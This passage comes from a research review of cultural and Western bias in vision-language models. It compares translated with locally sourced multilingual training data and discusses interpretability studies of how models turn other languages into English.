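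A ratio also exaggerates small changes when its denominator is small. The rise from 2.71 to 5.50 came mostly from a fall in the score on Chinese speakers' labels, from 8.9 to 4.0 per cent. The gap between the two groups grew by only about three points, from 15.2 to 18.1. If the lower score had been 5.0 per cent instead of 4.0, the ratio would have been 4.4. The comparison of released models has a similar problem. Switching from English to Chinese prompts reduced the bias in 15 of 30 cases, but in one of those 15 the model could name only about 0.4 per cent of the objects in either region.

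For question answering, the absolute size of the ratio means little, because the Western and Chinese questions come from different tests. The Western test, A-OKVQA, uses pictures from MS-COCO, as does the instruction data. All six models were therefore trained on the kind of photograph used in the Western questions, and perhaps on some of the same photographs. This can't explain why Baichuan 2 had a lower ratio than Llama 2, since both were trained on the same instruction data.

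Ananthram and colleagues chose East Asia partly because Chinese was the only non-Western language with a base model comparable to Llama 2. They argue that the bias they measured is a minimum because models have even less data on other cultures, but they didn't test those cultures. *GIMMICK* (2025), a broader set of cultural tests, gives this argument some support, since models generally score highest on Western and Asian subjects. On one task, however, the order of the regions was mostly reversed. No one has yet measured the bias ratio for Ethiopia with questions in Amharic.

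Training on more Chinese text doesn't necessarily give a model a Chinese outlook, either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gave text-only models survey questions in English and placed their answers on a map of human values. Three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, landed in the self-expression half of the map, alongside American and European models. The survey involved no images, but the result fits that of the six matched models, where Chinese text made much less difference when the prompts were in English.

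### Tests with other base models

No one seems to have repeated the bias-ratio experiment with newer base models, but several teams have swapped the base model in otherwise matched VLMs. *TowerVision* (Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemma 2 with Tower+, which is Gemma 2 trained further on multilingual text, so the two are a closer pair than Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. With the instruction-tuned versions at two billion parameters, replacing Gemma 2 with Tower+ raised the score on the non-English part of ALM-bench from 75.1 to 81.1 per cent and the English score from 75.0 to 77.1. At nine billion parameters, the non-English score rose from 81.5 to 85.2 and the English score from 79.6 to 83.6.

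This supports the view that multilingual text helps a VLM with cultural questions. It doesn't show that the text reduces Western bias, because 18 of the 23 languages in the test are European and the team didn't compare Western with non-Western pictures. At nine billion parameters, the English score rose slightly more than the non-English one, so Tower+ may simply be a better model.

Basque is the main counterexample. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* compares VLMs built on Llama 3.1 with VLMs built on Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. Averaged over three tests in English and Basque, the best Llama and Latxa VLMs scored 61 and 62 per cent. When people compared the models' free-form replies in Basque, they called 54 per cent of the pairs a tie, preferred Latxa in 23 per cent and preferred Llama in 20 per cent. A base model with little Basque was therefore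 good enough, provided that the image training data included some Basque.

But the tests were translated from English and had no particular connection with Basque culture. A model can learn from translated examples how to say in Basque that a dog is chasing a ball, but not what a Basque festival means. Latxa also contributed indirectly to its competitor's training, because the team used a larger version of it to translate the instruction data. Translated picture data had similar benefits in better-resourced languages. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, trained three models on examples in five European languages and found consistent gains on translated tests in the four non-English languages.

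In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024) trained 14 models with different base models, vision encoders and languages of training data. They had noticed that LLaVA models often switch to English when a question comes with a picture. Using a base model that was good at Chinese reduced switching by 17 percentage points for Chinese questions, and using one that was good at German reduced it by seven for German questions. Translating the training data into the language of the question increased switching by 16 points for Chinese and 37 for German. No change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The base model clearly affects which language a VLM replies in, but this experiment was too imprecise to show whether it also affects accuracy.

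### What the pictures contribute

Ananthram and colleagues kept the pictures the same and changed the text. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did nearly the reverse. They trained dual encoders using three datasets of captioned web pictures. The first included only pictures with English captions, which is a common way to filter such data. The second included pictures from around the world with captions in their original languages, and the third was the same worldwide set with all captions machine-translated into English.

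The English-only set and the translated worldwide set both have English captions, so comparing them separates the effect of the data's content from that of its language. The sets differ in which pictures they contain and what people wrote about them. The team trained three encoders on each set, each on 10 billion pairs, to check that differences in accuracy were not due to chance. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

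| Test | English-only pairs | Worldwide pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Country of a photograph (GeoDE, 25 examples per country) | 23.2 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures | 70.4 | 68.2 |

Some errors of the English-only encoders resemble the case of the wildfire and Guy Fawkes Night. They mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and the cathedral of São Paulo for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. Their accuracy on household objects also depended more on wealth than that of encoders trained on the translated worldwide pairs. It was 29.9 per cent for the poorest homes and 62.4 per cent for the richest, a gap of 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 for the other encoders.

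The country test is the most relevant to VLMs because it uses only the image half of the dual encoder, which is the half that developers keep. Pouget and colleagues froze this half and trained a simple classifier on its vectors. The large difference in accuracy means that training on English-only data left the vectors with less information about where a picture came from. Recognising a country still falls well short of understanding its customs, as the tests with Indian dishes and dances showed.

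Of the concepts chosen by speakers of five languages, the worldwide pairs helped with the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese ones but not the Tamil or Swahili ones, perhaps because the web contains too few pictures of those. In a related experiment, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that translating all captions before selecting the best 30 per cent of pairs improved the recognition of everyday objects in every region. The gain averaged 4.2 per cent and was largest in Africa, at 5.5 per cent.

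If rare subjects are the problem, much larger collections should help. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, using WebLI-100B, a collection of 100 billion pairs of web pictures and text. They trained one set of dual encoders on the full collection once and another on a tenth of it ten times, so that both had the same amount of training. The two sets scored about the same on standard Western tests, but the encoders trained on the full collection did significantly better on tests of cultural diversity. One of them identified the country of Dollar Street photographs 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for its counterpart. The gains in naming objects and landmarks were much smaller than in this kind of task.

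The full collection also helped low-resource languages more than others, although Swahili made up only 0.046 per cent of the data and Telugu 0.036 per cent, compared with 35.4 per cent for English. Raising the share of each of seven low-resource languages to 1 per cent improved retrieval considerably in those languages and lowered it slightly in the others. Developers often use an existing model to discard pairs in which the text seems not to match the picture. Such filtering improved results on Western tests but lowered them on tests of cultural diversity, presumably because the filtering model was worse at recognising unfamiliar subjects.

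The studies by Pouget and Wang do not establish that a better encoder makes a better VLM. Pouget and colleagues did not test models that write answers. Wang and colleagues built their encoders into PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, and found no consistent benefit from the larger collection. With the encoder frozen, the average score was 73.6 per cent for one billion pairs, 72.7 for 10 billion and 73.9 for 100 billion. But they grouped these tests under meaning, text in images, multilingual tasks and remote sensing, with no separate group for culture, so they may have missed a cultural gain.

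### Two causes that add up

Training results suggest that both text and pictures matter, though some researchers treat them as rival explanations. *MELLA* (2025) argues that language alone can't transfer cultural knowledge, and that a model has to see culturally important things paired with text from the culture itself. The results with Baichuan 2 contradict the strict version of this claim. Neither base model received any Chinese captions written by people in China during the joint training, yet the one with more Chinese text did much better on photographs from China. *No Filter* contradicts the opposite claim, that only the text matters, because its encoders improved when the pictures changed, even though every caption was in English.

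A VLM's training pictures mainly affect what it can recognise, and its training text mainly affects what it knows about local customs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a VLM recognises the relevant object in 60 per cent of photographs and knows the relevant custom in 50 per cent of cases. If the two are independent, it answers 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent, of the questions correctly. Raising the first figure to 90 per cent gives 45 per cent correct answers, and raising the second to 90 gives 54. Raising both gives 81, a gain of 51 points. This is more than the sum of the separate gains (15 and 24) because improving one part helps more when the other is already good.

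*TowerVision* comes closest to measuring both causes in one family of models. The next table shows how each change affected the percentage score on the non-English part of ALM-bench.

| Change | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More multilingual base model | 75.1 → 81.1 | 81.5 → 85.2 |
| More multilingual vision encoder, English-only picture data | 60.2 → 67.1 | 81.2 → 81.1 |
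| More multilingual vision encoder, multilingual picture data | 80.7 → 81.1 | 84.4 → 85.2 |
| Multilingual instead of English-only picture data | 67.1 → 81.1 | 81.1 → 85.2 |
| Translated captions added when training the connector | 81.1 → 79.3 | 85.2 → 84.1 |

In the smaller model, multilingual picture data raised the score by 14 points, more than twice as much as the better base model did. In the larger model, the two gains were almost equal. The encoder mattered only when the model was small and had no multilingual picture data. The language model therefore has no fixed share of the bias, because the effect of each part depends on the others. The multilingual data from Viveiros and colleagues also included questions about particular cultures, so its benefit comes from both language and content. Translated captions for the connector had no clear benefit, much like the bilingual fusion data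 in the experiment by Ananthram and colleagues.

For a language such as Amharic, getting enough text is the harder problem. The 0.13 per cent of Llama 2's training data that was Chinese comes to about 2.6 billion tokens, and asking in Chinese did not reduce the bias on questions. The African Languages Lab gathered a similar amount of Amharic, 2.94 billion tokens. Baichuan 2 probably had several hundred times as much Chinese as Llama 2, more than anyone could collect in Amharic. Token counts aren't strictly comparable between languages, and a model may also learn about Ethiopia from English text. Pictures from Ethiopia may be easier to add, since the experiments with translated captions suggest that an encoder can learn from them even when the text is in English. But the lack of progress on Swahili concepts suggests that keeping whatever the web already contains will not be enough.

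## Comparisons of translated and locally sourced training data

Very little visual instruction data exists in languages like Amharic, while English has millions of examples. Most makers of multilingual VLMs therefore translate English examples by machine, which is one of the two suspected causes of cultural bias. Translation errors could teach the model poor Amharic or wrong facts. Better translation would fix this, but even flawless translations could teach the model nothing about Ethiopia, because the pictures and questions came from elsewhere.

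### What translation changes in an example

Developers usually start with English questions and answers about mostly Western pictures. They machine-translate the text, filter out faulty examples, and train the model on the rest, mixed with English originals.

*Aya Vision* (Dash, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a longer version of this procedure. The photograph shows a French press, a coffee maker with a plunger. The English question is what kind of beverage is in it, and the answer is "Coffee". A model first expanded the answer into a paragraph that gave the dark liquid, a spoon, and a cosy setting with a lit candle and autumn decorations as evidence of coffee. NLLB, an open translation system, then translated the text into Chinese. It translated "press" as the news media in the question and as a printing machine in the answer. It also left some words untranslated, including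 the one for the candle.

A language model then repaired the translation. The repaired question reads fluently and names the coffee maker correctly, but it now asks which drink people usually make in a French press, so a reader can answer it without the picture. In another example, the English answer lists the labelled parts of a heart, including the mitral valve. NLLB garbled that term, and the repaired text calls it the "centre of the heart". The total number of parts is still right, so a filter that checked only the final answer would miss the mistake.

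Neither step changed the photograph or the assumptions behind the answer, so a candle and autumn decorations still count as signs of coffee. Cut grass and incense would be better signs in an Ethiopian living room, but correcting the Chinese or Amharic text would not add them.

Developers still rely on this procedure. In *Înțelegi românește?*, Masala, Leordeanu and colleagues (2026) even translated the words inside pictures for a Romanian VLM. Their software extracts the text, translates it and puts it back in the same place, in a similar font and size. Only about 12 per cent of their 3.17 million training examples were originally in Romanian. These were 375,000 pages from Romanian PDF files, used to train the model to read text.

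Translated tests have similar weaknesses. For *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026), annotators corrected machine translations of 135 picture questions into six languages used in South-East Asia. They were warned about shifts in meaning, idioms translated literally and inconsistent terms. Correcting such errors makes a test more reliable but doesn't change how well its pictures represent South-East Asia.

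### Four ways of making multilingual data

Geigle, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *mBLIP*, made an early multilingual VLM by translating English examples with NLLB. They left many short answers in English because translation systems often mistranslate single words without context. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2024), in *PALO*, used GPT-3.5. The model's first translations had errors in grammatical gender and punctuation and left some English words untranslated. Native speakers corrected 1,000 conversations in each language, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the corrections before translating the rest.

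For Pangea, Yue and colleagues also tried NLLB, but it mistranslated programming keywords, so they switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares the three models with Aya Vision.

| Model | Languages besides English | Examples not in English, per cent | Repair or filtering of translations | Locally sourced part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBLIP | 95 | 56 | Translating short answers back to check them | None |
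| PALO | 9 | about 67 | Fine-tuning the translator on human corrections | None |
| Pangea | 38 | 60 | Fixing or dropping examples with missing parts | 1.5 million examples |
| Aya Vision | 22 | 35 | Rewriting by a second language model | None described |

Pangea's local examples began as 10 million web pictures with short captions in many languages. A Llama model discarded about 60 per cent because their captions had no link to a particular country, and further filtering left a million. Gemini wrote a longer caption for each in the local language, along with up to two questions and answers. The pictures and names therefore came from the local web, but the choice of questions came from Gemini. In one example, Gemini used the original caption to identify the head of the Walt Disney Company beside a model of Shanghai Disneyland, a subject only loosely connected to Chinese culture.

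Geigle and colleagues also tested how much translated data to use, cutting the English share from 44 to 8 per cent and raising the Lao share from 0.003 to 0.3 per cent. Average scores in languages other than English changed by no more than 1.3 points on three tests. The team suggests that the languages in the base model's training text matter more than those in the translated data, which is consistent with the experiments that swapped base models.

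For Pangea, Yue and colleagues varied the share of English in a training set of 500,000 English and translated examples. Scores in other languages peaked when 40 per cent of the examples were in English. They were lower with no English and fell sharply with only English. Dash and colleagues found that raising the share of languages other than English from 35 to 67 per cent made Aya Vision's replies slightly worse, which they attribute partly to repeating the same translated examples.

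These experiments can help a developer choose a mixture, but they don't show whether translated data causes cultural bias. Testing that would have required replacing translated examples with local ones while keeping everything else the same.

### Large gains on translated tests, small gains on local ones

A model can learn to answer in other languages from translated data. On a test with answers in six languages other than English, mBLIP scored 41.0 per cent. A version trained with only English answers to one large set of questions scored 15.5 per cent because it mostly replied in English.

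PALO shows the benefit more directly because it was trained in nearly the same way as LLaVA-1.5, with translated conversations added. On a translated test with 24 pictures and 60 questions, the seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 13.9 to 51.7 in Bengali and from 29.4 to 57.6 in Hindi, but fell from 67.9 to 64.2 in English. A version trained only on the Bengali conversations scored 34.8 in Bengali, so examples in English and other languages must also have helped.

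Yue and colleagues later evaluated both models on the same translated test and on CVQA, which uses local pictures and questions. The table gives average scores in languages other than English.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | PALO 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translated conversations about pictures | 40.8 | 71.2 |
| CVQA | 36.5 | 39.2 |

PALO gained 30 points on the translated test but less than three on CVQA. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because CVQA includes many languages that PALO didn't learn and lets models choose from four answers. But it fits the view that translated examples mainly teach a model to converse in a language, and it shows no sign that they made PALO worse at cultural questions.

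The results for Aya Vision are similar. On Aya Vision's own test, an AI judge preferred its replies to Pangea's in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. Masala and colleagues point out that this test uses the same pictures for every language. On CVQA, Aya Vision scored 61.9 per cent and Pangea 60.5 in the languages Aya Vision supports. Dash and colleagues say their improved data raised Aya Vision's share of comparisons won from 40.9 to 58.1 per cent, before other changes to the model. That data had longer answers as well as repaired translations, so it is unclear how much the repairs contributed.

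### Native and translated instructions without pictures

The cleanest comparison of native and translated data comes from text-only language models. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. One version of each model was trained on instructions written by native speakers. The others were trained on the same number of instructions translated from English by Google Translate or by Command R, a language model from Cohere. The Spanish sets had 3,854 examples, the Chinese sets had 3,944 and the Russian sets had only 423.

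Whether native data looked better depended on the test. The table shows the scores of Qwen1.5 7B.

| Test | Native | Command R | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, exam questions written in Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| XQuAD, finding answers in a passage, translated | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions, translated | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics, translated | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |

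Chen and colleagues found that native instructions outperformed translated ones mainly on tests written in the language concerned and on tests where the model has to produce its own answer, such as XQuAD. A developer who used only the translated MMLU would miss this difference. In one exception, when GPT-4 Turbo judged longer replies, native data had a large advantage on translated questions but not on native ones.

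The team then separated the effects of translation errors from those of missing local content by translating the native instructions into English and back. This kept the content but added errors from both translations. The next table shows the results on CMMLU, including those for models trained on instructions translated from English.

| Base model | Native | Native, to English and back (Google) | From English (Google) | Native, to English and back (Command R) | From English (Command R) |
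|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 31.6 | 30.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 72.3 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 78.2 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 77.5 | 76.2 |

With Google Translate, Qwen1.5 7B lost 1.8 points when the Chinese instructions were translated into English and back, and another 2.9 when they were replaced with instructions of English origin. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation errors. Across the four models, however, replacing the instructions accounts for 69 per cent of the total loss with Google Translate but only 40 per cent with Command R, so which factor does more harm depends on the translator. The Russian results were mixed, which isn't surprising with 423 examples.

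A further experiment suggests a different explanation for the Chinese results. When the team trained the models at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, so that each example changed them much less, the choice of data hardly mattered. Qwen1.5 7B scored about 72 with all three kinds of data, almost the same as with native data at the usual rate. The model had apparently learned little about China from the native instructions, while the translated ones had weakened its ability to use what it already knew. A VLM might also lose cultural knowledge from its base model in this way, but these experiments did not include images.

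### MELLA: captions from local websites

*MELLA* tries to teach language and local knowledge with separate data. The team collected pictures from 24 websites in Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. The paper describes all eight languages as low-resource, although Russian and several others have a great deal of text online.

About 2.7 million pictures came with alt text, the short caption that a website attaches to an image. These captions often name local people, places and events. For another 4.1 million examples, a model wrote a detailed English description, which a commercial service then translated. The descriptions are about 18 times as long as the captions.

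The team fine-tuned two open models on 80,000 to 140,000 examples per language. It measured local knowledge by checking whether a reply contained keywords from alt text that the model had not seen. It assessed language with METEOR, which compares the wording of a reply with a reference description. The table gives averages of the published scores across the eight languages.

| Training data | InternVL2 8B, keywords found, per cent | InternVL2 8B, METEOR | Qwen2-VL 7B, keywords found, per cent | Qwen2-VL 7B, METEOR |
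|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.8 | – | 2.2 | – |
| Translated descriptions | 2.3 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 24.7 |
| Local captions | 7.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Descriptions, then captions | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Both together | 6.4 | 16.9 | 3.0 | 21.1 |

For InternVL2, local captions roughly quadrupled the share of keywords found, while translated descriptions barely changed it. Training on local captions alone also made the model's replies very short, which lowers METEOR scores even when a reply is correct. Training on both kept most of the benefits of each. For Qwen2-VL, local captions worked hardly better than translated descriptions, and the best result was only 3.5 per cent.

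The test also favours the captions because both come from the same websites. A model trained on the captions could learn which details those sites usually mention. The team reports little overlap between training and test pictures and finds gains for rare names as well as common ones, so memorised names probably don't explain the whole improvement.

In a separate check, eight volunteers compared replies from InternVL2 before and after training on both kinds of data. They favoured the trained model in seven languages, choosing it in 45.5 per cent of comparisons in Serbian and up to 95.4 per cent in Thai. In Russian, they preferred the original model in 69.3 per cent of comparisons and the trained one in 15.6 per cent.

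The team argues that the results show the limits of translation, but its English descriptions lacked local knowledge even before they were translated. The team had prompted the model to describe only what was visible and not to identify people or speculate about culture. For a photograph of a Saudi prince, the description might mention the headdress but not the name, and a perfect Arabic translation wouldn't add it. A fairer test of translation would be to translate the local captions into English and back, then train on the results.

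### CulturalGround: questions from a knowledge base

Local websites provide patchy training data for languages that have few of them. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. The researchers selected entries linked to 42 countries, found pictures for them and used templates to write questions in 39 languages. For example, they turned a person's place of birth into the question "Where was this person born?" They then used language models to make the questions sound more natural and VLMs to remove those that didn't match their pictures.

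The resulting dataset, CulturalGround, has 22 million questions and answers. The team trained Pangea further on a large part of it, along with 5.8 million of Pangea's original examples to keep its general skills. The new model, CulturalPangea, averaged 60.3 per cent on seven tests, compared with 55.3 for Pangea.

| Test | Pangea | CulturalPangea |
|---|---|---|
| MERLIN, recognising people, places and things | 66.0 | 81.1 |
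| ALM-bench | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| CVQA | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| MaRVL, judging statements about pairs of pictures | 78.7 | 80.3 |

The average gain falls from 5.0 points to 3.3 when MERLIN is excluded and only the other six tests are counted. Training on names and facts mostly made the model better at recognising things. The team had also added 90,000 examples from another dataset to improve recognition. On ALM-bench, accuracy rose from 64.4 to 71.8 per cent on heritage, but improved by less than 1 per cent on festivals and about 2 per cent on religion. Wikidata can supply the name and origin of an Ethiopian coffee pot, but it is less likely to include the reason a guest should stay for the third cup. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains little about social norms.

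Scores for low-resource languages also rose on ALM-bench, by 15.0 points for Sinhala and 5.3 for Amharic. ALM-bench averages only about 230 questions per language, so the Amharic gain amounts to about a dozen questions. More surprisingly, 17 languages absent from CulturalGround gained an average of 3.3 points, nearly as much as the 3.6 for the whole test. The team believes the model applied facts it had learned in one language to questions in another, but it may also have become better at answering this kind of question in general.

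CulturalPangea received much extra training that Pangea did not, with new pictures, topics and question formats. The team didn't train another copy of Pangea for equally long on translated examples. The gain therefore shows that the extra training as a whole helped, but not that native content was the reason or that translated data had done harm. CultureVLM has a similar problem, since its fine-tuned model improved far more on questions like those in its training set than on CVQA. Local content also doesn't guarantee a large gain. In NormViz, training on the same norms as the test helped little more than training on other norms.

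### How to separate translation from content

Suppose a team adds 100,000 local examples to a VLM's translated training data, and the model's score on questions about Ethiopia rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The larger amount of data, the Ethiopian pictures, the new topics or the more natural Amharic could each explain the rise. If the same local examples in machine-translated Amharic had raised the score to 44, the more natural Amharic would account for only one of the 15 points.

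To compare translated and locally sourced training data, a team could ask bilingual Ethiopians to photograph local scenes and write each question and answer in both Amharic and English, as the contributors to Afri-MCQA did. The team could then create four training sets of equal size, with similar question formats and answer lengths.

| Pictures and questions | Amharic written by people | Amharic translated by machine from English |
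|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian | A | B |
| Western | C | D |

For set C, people would translate the Western questions into Amharic. If each letter stands for the score of a model trained on that set, then

A − D = (A − B) + (B − D)

A − D is the full advantage of local data. A − B is the loss from machine translation, since A and B have the same pictures and questions. B − D is the effect of local content, since the text of both is machine-translated. The difference between C and D would show whether translation does less harm to Western examples, which might happen if the software can translate "French press" but not the name of an Ethiopian coffee pot. Another set could pair Ethiopian pictures with ordinary questions, such as how many cups are on the tray, to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the topics.

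Each set would need several training runs from the same base model, at more than one learning rate, because the learning rate changed the result for text. The test would use new pictures and questions by Ethiopians, in both Amharic and English. A model that improved only in Amharic would have learned more Amharic, while one that improved in both languages would have learned something about Ethiopia or about reading such pictures.

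No published VLM study, including those from 2026, appears to have made this comparison. *MELLA* comes close but removed local knowledge from examples before translating them. Masala and colleagues compare vision encoders, base language models and the use of document data, but not native and translated questions about the same pictures. Chen and colleagues' experiment with text is the nearest equivalent, and its results may not carry over to Amharic. Dash and colleagues note that language models may translate less well into low-resource languages, so translation errors could account for more of the loss in Amharic than in Chinese.

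## Measurements inside the models: how English affects the reading of images

Experiments can show that training a VLM on different text or pictures changes its answers, but they don't show what happens between the question and the answer. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes along the way, and they have found that many language models turn other languages into something close to English before they reply. A model that does this with an Amharic question about a coffee ceremony might lose part of the question's meaning or pick up Western associations. Most of the evidence concerns only the turn towards English and provides little information about either effect.

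### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Ananthram and colleagues applied to their VLMs, reads the hidden state after any layer as if it were the last one:

p = softmax(W · h)

Here h is the hidden state after the chosen layer, and W is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is about to write *buna*, the Amharic word for coffee. Halfway through the layers, the lens might give "coffee" the highest probability, and *buna* might rank first only near the end.

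*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of detour through English in text-only Llama models, and later studies found it in other language models. The hidden states of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 suggest that it also occurs when the input includes a picture, and that more Chinese training text weakens it.

The lens shows which words a state is close to, but not how the model uses that state. A state can also look more English than it is if the vocabulary has few Amharic tokens.

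### Text turns to English before the picture becomes readable

In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the lens to compare how a VLM processes text and pictures. They took 100 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and had GPT-5.1 translate the captions into seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Thai. They then showed LLaVA-1.5 each photograph with a translated caption and asked it, in the caption's language, whether the caption was accurate.

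The team counted a text token as English if any of the lens's five most probable words for it was English. For the picture, they took the image vectors that covered a labelled object, such as a dog, and checked whether any of the five most probable words matched the object's English label.

The text became readable as English within layers 1 to 5. The image vectors rarely matched their labels until after layer 20 (the smaller version of the model has 32 layers and the larger has 40). Du and colleagues infer that the model translates the question before the picture can guide the translation. They think this helps explain why pictures do little to narrow the gap between languages.

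The rule for counting English tokens is lenient, because a token counts if any of the five words is English. If each word had an independent 40 per cent chance of being English, 92 per cent of the tokens would count (1 − 0.6⁵). LLaVA-1.5's base model is a version of Llama 2, whose vocabulary comes from mostly English text, so some English words would probably appear among the five whatever the model was doing. A second measure avoids this weakness by comparing the average hidden state for the translated text with that for the English original. This similarity also rose quickly in the early layers, but a comparison with an unrelated English caption would help to show how much of it reflects shared meaning.

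The late appearance of the labels is harder to interpret. Text enters the model as words, so the lens should find words near the start. An image vector can carry information about a dog without lying close to the word "dog", and later layers may be able to use that information as it is. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the lens measures what they can decode, which may differ from what the model uses.

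### Replacing the picture with noise

To test whether the picture affects the early shift towards English, the team replaced each photograph with random noise of the same average colour and contrast. If the picture guided the translation, removing it should change the result.

The share of text tokens readable as English changed very little. Over the first ten layers, it differed by 0.016 percentage points in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and by 1.18 points in the larger one. In six other models, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, the difference was at most about one point.

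This is good evidence that the turn towards English doesn't depend on the picture, but much weaker evidence that the picture fails to influence the meaning. The Spanish word *banco* can mean a bank or a bench, and a photograph of a park should favour "bench". But both translations are English, so the measured share would be the same whichever meaning the model used. The captions were also full descriptions, which are mostly clear without a picture. A better test would use ambiguous words and check which English meaning appears at each layer.

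The translations add some uncertainty too. In the published example, the Swahili caption for a photograph of a baseball batter mentions *soka*, which means football.

### A training fix, and what it does for cultural questions

Du and colleagues also tried to make the picture readable earlier. Their method, ANCHOR, fine-tunes the connector and the first ten layers of LLaVA-1.5 on 135,000 examples that GPT-5.1 translated into nine languages. Besides the usual training goal, it rewards the model when its image vectors at layer 10 resemble those that the SigLIP encoder produces for the same parts of the picture. The quantity that training reduces is

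total loss = usual loss − 0.4 × average similarity to SigLIP's vectors

The next table shows the smaller model's average accuracy in per cent. "Ordinary fine-tuning" is a standard method that adds a small set of weights throughout the language model. "Early layers only" trains the same layers as ANCHOR without the reward for similarity.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early layers only | ANCHOR |
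|---|---|---|---|---|
| xMMMU, translated exam questions with pictures | 32.2 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| MaXM, questions about pictures from several regions | 24.7 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 32.4 |
| CVQA, all 39 pairs of language and country | 41.6 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the added reward, which raises scores by 3.4 to 6.0 points. On CVQA, nearly all of that gain recovers points lost by training the early layers, and the final model scores only 0.4 points higher than the original. On MaXM, ordinary fine-tuning alone produces 6.0 of the 7.7 points gained.

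The results for African languages in CVQA are also discouraging. The smaller model scored 26.5 per cent in Amharic before the training and 26.4 per cent after it, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Its Swahili score stayed at 36.3 per cent, although Swahili was one of the nine training languages. The larger model improved in Swahili, from 42.9 to 46.0 per cent, but remained near chance in Amharic.

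The team also tested ANCHOR on LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3, where it scored 1.6 to 2.5 points higher on CVQA than ordinary fine-tuning. These gains may not be improvements over the original models, because ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's score by 1.6 points.

After the training, the picture had more influence on the early layers, as intended. In one Portuguese example, the original model answered "laptop" when the correct answer was "table", and the ANCHOR model answered *mesa*, the Portuguese word for "table". Making image content available earlier could plausibly fix such mistakes about what is in a picture without teaching the model anything about local customs, which would be consistent with the tiny gain on CVQA.

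### Where Swahili captions go wrong in a dual encoder

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied the text half of dual encoders, which match pictures with captions but do not generate text. Their main test measures how often an encoder, given a picture and 1,000 captions in one language, ranks the right caption first. MetaCLIP 2, an encoder from Meta, averaged 78.1 per cent in six well-resourced languages and 44.1 per cent in five low-resource ones (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). SigLIP 2 averaged 63.3 and 21.7 per cent respectively.

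One suspected cause was that each caption's vector carries a strong signal of its language, which might crowd out its meaning. A simple classifier could indeed identify the language from the vector more than 99 per cent of the time. The team removed this signal with LEACE, a method that changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the language. The classifier then did no better than chance, but retrieval hardly changed. MetaCLIP 2's average for the low-resource languages fell from 44.1 to 43.0 per cent, and SigLIP 2's from 21.7 to 21.6. Removing random directions from the vectors had about the same effect.

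That rules out the simplest version of the explanation. A more complex language signal remains possible, because when the team tried to erase one with a neural network, a classifier could still identify the language at least 65 per cent of the time.

#### Substituting one hidden state

The team then looked earlier in the encoder. As a caption passes through the layers, one token, usually the last, gathers information from the others, and its final state becomes the vector for the whole caption. With three layers still to go, the team replaced this token's state in a Swahili caption with the state from an English caption of the same picture. The remaining layers then ran as usual, with the Swahili states for all the other tokens. If h stands for the token's state, the change is

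h(Swahili caption) → h(English caption of the same picture)

MetaCLIP 2's score for Swahili rose from 22.1 to 69.1 per cent, nearly equal to its score for English captions (69.4). Its average for the five low-resource languages rose from 44.1 to 73.4 per cent, and SigLIP 2's rose from 21.7 to 66.6.

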